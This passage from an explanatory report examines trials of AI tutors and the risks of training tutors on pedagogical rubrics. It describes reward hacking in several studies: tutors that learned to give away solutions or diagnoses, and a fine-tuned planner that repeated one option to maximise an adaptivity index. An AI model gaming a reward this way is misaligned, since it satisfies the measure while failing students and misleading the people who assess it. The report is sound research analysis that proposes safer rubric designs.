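Use was even lower in a study of an AI literacy tutor described by LA School Report. Children were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, or 3 and 8 percent of the intended time. Carly Robinson, who led the research, told Chalkbeat in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that her team never got "close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor worked. Adding human tutors to encourage the children raised use but not achievement, according to Oreopoulos and Low.

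Only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend, so impressive results from those students may not apply to everyone else. Researchers call this the five-percent problem. Barshay gives the recent example of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But the students or their teachers chose how much to use it, and motivated students might have done better anyway.

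About half the students in Arizona reached two problems a week, an unusually high share, though only 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour. Jing Liu, who led both this study and the Maryland trial, thinks it helped that students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Teachers also chose the problems. Neither feature would add much to a rubric score based on the words in a transcript.

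Making a tutor easier to reach may not be enough to get students to use it more. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its chat window opened by default, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee results highlighted "how much motivation matters". SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* claims more broadly that an AI tutor's effectiveness depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the quality of the software. The trials support the general point that integration matters, but none has measured the two influences well enough to show that they are equal.

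Oreopoulos and colleagues tried giving students a reason to seek help. More than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district practised mathematics for one class period on NUMI, a platform built for the experiment. All of them had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, and the software randomly gave some of them an AI tutor that withheld answers. It also required a random half of each group to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, a student who got an answer from the tutor would still have to solve the next question alone.

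Unlike the Khanmigo trial, this design isolates the tutor's effect. Students with the tutor completed fewer questions but were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, especially when they had to get three in a row. On a test about a week later, students who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised than students who had only the rule, a marginally significant difference. The rule alone raised the share of students who got three in a row in that exercise by 28.7 percentage points but produced no clear gain on the later test.

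The tutor had the same model and guardrails whether or not the rule applied, so a rubric would probably give it a similar score either way. Oreopoulos and colleagues found the most promising results only when students had a reason to use the tutor well. If larger trials confirm this, developers will need to publish the conditions of use along with a tutor's rating, because a tutor with the same rating could be linked to a useful gain in one classroom and none in another.

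### What a trial would have to vary

A trial that compares an AI tutor with no tutor can't show whether a rubric's ratings predict learning, even if experts rate every message, because it yields only one average rating and one effect. If a tutor averages 6 out of 7 and its students gain 0.1 SD more than a control group, a tutor that averages 3 might have produced the same gain or a larger one.

Comparing two tutors is better, but only if they differ mainly in what the rubric measures. Bastani and colleagues came closest, since their two versions used the same underlying model and differed in ways a rater would notice. But they changed several things at once. The guarded tutor withheld answers and also offered hints designed with teachers, so any benefit from the hints would be credited to a rubric item on withholding answers.

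StudentBench's comparison of short and expanded prompts was a step towards testing directly whether higher rubric scores go with more learning, but it was too small and its results too mixed to settle the question. A larger trial would assign students to the prompts at random and use raters who didn't know which prompt a tutor had to confirm that the scores differed. If one version scored a point higher on particular items and its students did 0.05 SD better on an unaided test, that would be evidence that higher scores on those items go with more learning.

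The comparison should include everyone who was offered each version, because extra questions might lead some students to stop using the tutor. If the result is null, records of use would help show whether the better-rated teaching was ineffective or very few students received it.

### OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

OpenAI is building a system, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, that could supply much of the data for such a test. The company announced it in March 2026, with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative as partners. The suite links automated ratings of tutoring to measures of what the same students can do over time.

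| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches |
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in conversations and label features such as engagement and error correction |
| Quality graders | Score each moment for whether the student reached the goal and whether the interaction followed good teaching principles |
| Longitudinal graders | Track a student's engagement, persistence and metacognitive strategies across conversations |
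| Standardised measures | Test abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after use |

Schools can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations. Exam scores are the most useful of these for checking a rubric, because they don't come from the conversations that graders scored.

The quality graders combine how well the tutor follows teaching principles with whether the student reaches the goal, but a test of pedagogy should keep these apart. A student who already knows most of the material will often reach the goal however the tutor behaves, and will probably do well in the exam too, so the scores could predict exam results even if the teaching made no difference. OpenAI could avoid this by reporting the two scores separately.

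The longitudinal graders have a different weakness, since they can only assess what students type. A student who plans her revision on paper and asks ChatGPT one precise question may show less metacognition in her transcripts than a student who thinks aloud in the chat. If an update makes the model ask students about their plans, the graders will find more planning even if students plan no more than before. The standardised measures and outside exams are therefore needed to check the graders' results.

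In its March announcement, OpenAI said that the partners were studying the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months, and that validation was under way through a randomised trial. The announcement contains no results from Estonia, and OpenAI didn't specify in it what the trial assigns at random.

The choice of comparison matters more than the number of students. If the trial compares access to ChatGPT with no access, it will be a larger version of the trials in Tennessee and Maryland, and the quality graders will have no fair comparison. If it assigns students to different system instructions, it could test whether the version with higher quality scores also leads to higher exam scores. With 10,000 individually assigned students in each of two groups, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.04 SD. Assigning whole schools would make it much less precise.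 If students used the tutor as rarely as those in Tennessee did, a version would have to improve results by about 0.24 SD at full use to produce an average difference of 0.04 SD.

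## Training a tutor to score higher: the adaptivity index experiment

Developers can also use a rubric to train a tutor. They score the model's replies, train it to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones, and repeat until the scores rise. Even a rubric that ranks existing tutors correctly can be a poor training target, because training can produce behaviour that no existing tutor shows.

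Suppose most AI tutors ask too few questions, so the ones that ask more teach better. A rubric that counts questions will rank these tutors correctly. But a developer who trains a tutor to maximise the count will get one that asks a question in every message, even when a confused student needs an explanation. Checking the rubric against existing tutors would not have revealed this problem, because none of them asked so many questions.

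*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when training on a proxy produces worse results on the real goal than ordinary behaviour did. A proxy is a measure that stands in for the real goal and correlates with it under ordinary behaviour. For example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a system trained to raise average speed did worse than typical human drivers. The general problem, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is known as Goodhart's law.

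### Rewarding tutors for judged scaffolding

Language models often supply the reward when researchers train tutors. In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a biology student. Two tutors, GPT-4 and a smaller model, answered each of the student's messages. Each tutor also labelled the student's answer, its own next action and the stage of the problem. Whenever the two tutors' labels differed, the researchers counted GPT-4's reply as the better one and trained the smaller model to prefer it.

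On new conversations, a Llama model trained this way matched GPT-4's labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on example replies. A Mistral model matched them 74 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller models acted more like GPT-4 after this training, which is an improvement only if GPT-4 teaches well. No students took part, and Sonkar and colleagues call for user studies.

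Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Their tutor, a small Qwen model, taught mathematics to a Llama model. After each conversation, the student model attempted the same problem several times with the conversation still in view. An LLM judge also checked whether the tutor had leaked the solution and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

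reward = student's solve rate − λ if any verdict was negative,

where λ is a penalty that the researchers choose. Suppose a tutor that gives the answer away gets the student to 90 percent, and one that only guides gets the student to 50 percent. With λ = 0.25, giving the answer away earns 0.65 and guiding earns 0.50. With λ = 0.75, giving it away earns only 0.15.

The table shows the results of training with different rewards. The teaching score comes from the MathTutorBench scorer, which rates hints higher than solutions and was not used in training.

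| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate | Conversations with a leaked solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| No penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judge's verdicts only | 7.6 points | 3.4% | 3.9 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away solutions. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports the same shortcut in medical teaching, where a tutor rewarded when students reached the right diagnosis learned to reveal it early. In the adaptivity index experiment, a tutor rewarded only by the judge's verdicts leaked very little, but the student model improved less than it had with the untrained tutor. A tutor can therefore satisfy a judge of pedagogy while doing little to help students learn.

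Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say they did not validate the method with real students. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a later paper by members of the same group, also used a simulated student but gave it a harder exam. The student model had to solve a new variant of the problem without seeing anything the tutor had said. The 2025 tutor produced a gain of 0.13, where 1 is the largest possible improvement, compared with 0.14 for the model it was built from. It gave away the solution in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 93 percent for the original model. Its teaching score was nevertheless higher, at 6.78 compared with 5.75.

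Training thus raised the tutor's score without improving the simulated student's results on a new problem. This is only weak evidence that real students would gain nothing, because results on the simulated exam differ little between tutors. All the competent tutors, including much stronger models, scored between 0.19 and 0.29.

The same researchers then trained new tutors on this harder exam, giving no reward for any conversation in which the tutor made a false statement or gave away the solution. In their largest model, guiding questions and requests for justification rose from 32 to 63 percent of the tutor's moves, while the share assigning independent work fell to zero. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so the tutor was never rewarded for letting the student try the next one alone, which good teachers do as students improve.

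Training on a rubric can also produce a tutor that teachers prefer. *PEARL* used a judge that scored whole conversations on eight dimensions. Reinforcement learning at first raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 but lengthened conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. After the researchers changed how they combined the scores and added a penalty for extra turns, conversations averaged 6.9 rounds and the score reached 92.9. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to its base model 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half. In *TACT* (2026), 50 English learners rated a tutor trained on a taxonomy of teaching moves 0.39 points higher than its base model on a seven-point scale. Neither result measures what students learned.

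The best evidence that reinforcement learning can help students comes from a different use of it, choosing which problem a student should practise next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a system. According to Adak and colleagues, high-school students who used it for five months did better on an unaided final exam than students who practised problems in a fixed order. The system's reward did not depend on a judge's opinion of the tutor's scaffolding.

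### An index built from 25 choices

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested more directly whether a tutor improves when its score on a pedagogical measure rises. Their adaptivity index measures whether a tutor's decisions suit a particular learner, which Google's adaptation items only touch on.

The tutor reads a roughly 100-word description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five decisions: how complex the content should be, what kind of thinking task to set, how much support to give, how the student should engage, and which approach to the subject to use. Each decision has four options, and a full plan contains 25 decisions. The tutor also writes a short description of each choice, but these descriptions don't count toward the index.

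The index scores each choice against two or three facts about the case, such as whether the learner is a novice. Tables based on theories of learning assign each combination a value from −1 to +1, and the index is the average of these values. The tables give the following values for the thinking task when a learner is building a skill and wants to remember and understand something.

| Thinking task | For the learner's stage | For the goal | Average |
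|---|---|---|---|
| Build a first picture of the idea | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| Practise repeatedly | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Apply the idea in a new context | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Connect it with other ideas | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

A teacher might plan to introduce the idea, have the student practise it twice, apply it somewhere new and finally connect it with other ideas. That plan scores

(0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.50 − 0.75) / 5 = +0.10.

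Five rounds of repeated practice score +0.75, the highest possible score. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if the same option is best for every activity, the highest-scoring plan is to choose it five times. Better values in the table might change which option scores highest, but the best plan would still repeat that option.

The index has this flaw because it scores the fifth activity as if the learner had made no progress since the first. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried letting the learner advance one stage every two activities. In the example above, the varied plan's score then rises to +0.30 and the repetitive plan's falls to +0.40. The highest-scoring plan is no longer pure repetition, but it is still odd because it ends by returning to a first picture of the idea. Across the real cases, the change shrank the repetitive plans' advantage from 0.37 to 0.07.

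### Higher scores and lower ratings

The researchers first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write plans for 2,000 cases. The plans scored +0.29 on average. The researchers couldn't retrain Gemini, because Google doesn't release its weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, instead. For each of 589 cases where the index suggested Gemini was weak, they worked out the highest-scoring plan and trained Qwen to produce it.

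Thirty-one educators then rated how well each plan suited the learner, on a scale from 1 to 5. All had education degrees and were taking a graduate programme on AI and education. In the first round they rated Gemini's plans for its 30 lowest-scoring and 8 highest-scoring cases. Several weeks later they rated the same cases again, with the fine-tuned Qwen's plans replacing Gemini's for the 30 low-scoring ones. They didn't know which plans had changed, or that an index existed.

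| | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 low-scoring cases, new plans | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 high-scoring cases, same plans | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The educators' ratings of the new plans fell on all six questions, five of which each covered a decision that the training had supposedly improved. The small change in their ratings of the eight unchanged cases was not significant, so the educators hadn't simply become harsher.

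Every plan from the fine-tuned model repeated the same choices across all five activities, including the plans for 200 cases it had never seen. It chose repeated practice as the thinking task for all 200 of those learners, whatever their knowledge or stage. The score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall adaptivity index rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because the other four decisions scored higher.

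The researchers also trained four models on plans that kept their variety. On the 589 training cases, the untrained Qwen scored 0.185 and the repetitive model 0.40. The best of the varied models scored 0.25, about a third of the repetitive model's gain, and the worst fell to 0.10. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that, in practice, a model can reach a high score only through repetition. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because each varied model corrected just one of the five decisions. A model trained to improve all five while keeping some variety might have scored higher.

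### Did repetition cause the fall in ratings?

The new plans differed from the old ones in their wording as well as their choices. The researchers had paired every training choice with a description from a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the model copied 748 of the 750 descriptions in its 30 new plans from that bank. Only 3 percent of the words in the descriptions also appeared in the account of the learner, compared with 21 percent in Gemini's plans. An educator could reasonably mark down such a plan for ignoring the learner even if its activities varied.

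Educators did notice the repetition. Two coders read a sample of their comments on each plan's weakest aspect and found complaints about monotony in 19 to 25 percent of comments on the new plans and at most 3 percent of comments on the original ones. Educators who complained gave an average rating of 2.2, and those who didn't gave 3.2. But 3.2 is still far below the original plans' 4.46, so most of the drop remains even among educators who didn't name repetition as the main weakness. Some of them may have disliked it without saying so. A fairer test would pair the repetitive choices with descriptions that the model wrote for each learner.

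The change of model is another possible cause, because no educator rated the plans Qwen produced before fine-tuning. On the 30 cases, however, those plans scored almost the same as Gemini's on the index (0.06 against 0.05), were almost equally varied, and referred to the learner about as often in their descriptions. So Qwen was probably not a much worse planner than Gemini to begin with, though educators might have noticed differences that these measures missed.

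The researchers' main conclusion is that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity", meaning that a measure can describe existing tutors well and still be harmful to train on. The first round of ratings also complicates this conclusion, because the index and the educators' ratings were not significantly correlated even before training (rank correlation −0.15, p = .39). The high-scoring and low-scoring cases were 0.54 apart on the index, more than the 0.37 that training later added, yet educators rated them about the same.

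The educators may have rated too generously for a relationship to appear, since 90 percent of their first ratings were 4 or 5. The index may also have been a poor measure from the start. For example, it scores some decisions against the learner's stage, but neither language model could reliably tell the stage from the case description, nor could a simple program trained to classify the texts. Tutors were therefore losing points for not responding to something the text hardly revealed. The experiment is strong evidence that raising this index doesn't make educators think a plan is better, but weaker evidence that a well-validated measure would also fail.

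No student followed any of the plans. Repeated practice can be effective, and the educators' dislike of it doesn't show that students would have learned less.

### Which rubrics have the same weakness?

Repetition is guaranteed to score highest only if a rubric scores each choice separately, applies the same standard every time and averages the results. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz say that every rubric-based teaching score they know of has the same form as the index, including those of Google and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. That claim is too broad, because Google's reviewers read a whole conversation and can mark a tutor down for repeating itself. The judge in the 2025 experiment also read whole conversations.

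MRBench is closer to the index because it labels each reply separately. But a student's messages change during a conversation, so a tutor can't locate every mistake by repeating one reply. It could still use the same kind of reply each time, such as a question about the next step. If that kind of reply gets good labels in most situations, training on the average label would tend to make it more common.

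The experiment also made repetition more certain than it would be in ordinary training, because the researchers calculated the best plans and gave them to the model to copy. A model trained by reinforcement learning would have to discover the flaw itself, and might take longer or settle on a different shortcut. Real tutors also write free text to a student who answers back, instead of choosing from a menu.

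More generally, averaging can hide a loss on one quality behind a gain on another, as it did for the thinking task. A veto prevents this for the qualities that matter most. For example, Macina and colleagues withheld the reward from any conversation that contained a false statement, even if the teaching was otherwise good.

Any rubric can also omit something important, even if the judge applies it perfectly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used medical and scientific questions to separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

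The better judge didn't solve the second problem. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including particular statements, so the trained model wrote answers that were more complete but also longer and less accurate. A tutor trained on TutorBench's lists of points to cover could plausibly do the same, which would be worse in tutoring because the student is supposed to supply some of those points.

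### Making a rubric safer to train on

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz draw nine design principles from their results. The table applies six of them to the sign error.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Publish the answer that would get the highest score | If the best possible session asks about signs in every message, the rubric is unsafe for training |
| Score the whole sequence as well as each step | Check whether the tutor gives less help as the student improves |
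| Measure adaptation as a difference | Change only whether the student has learned to add negative numbers, and score how the tutor's reply changes |
| Check that the text reveals what the tutor must respond to | Make sure a reader can tell that the student is a novice |
| Test recognition separately from teaching | Have the tutor state what the student knows before it chooses a reply |
| Publish measures that are not part of the score | Report how often the tutor repeats the same kind of question |

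The seventh principle is to compare each score with what random choices would score. Gemini seemed best at choosing an approach to the subject, with a score of +0.37, but random choices would have scored +0.25. The eighth is to include deliberately bad examples when experts rate tutors, so that the ratings don't all cluster at the top. The last is to score different levels of thinking separately instead of grouping them, because the models recognised some levels within a group much better than others.

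The first principle takes the least work to apply, and it would have exposed the index's flaw before any training. It is harder to apply to free conversation, where nobody can list every possible reply. A developer could instead train a trial version of the tutor on the rubric and have teachers read its conversations without seeing the scores. The teachers would notice monotony or needless questioning. Only a randomised trial comparing the old and new versions would show whether students also learn more.
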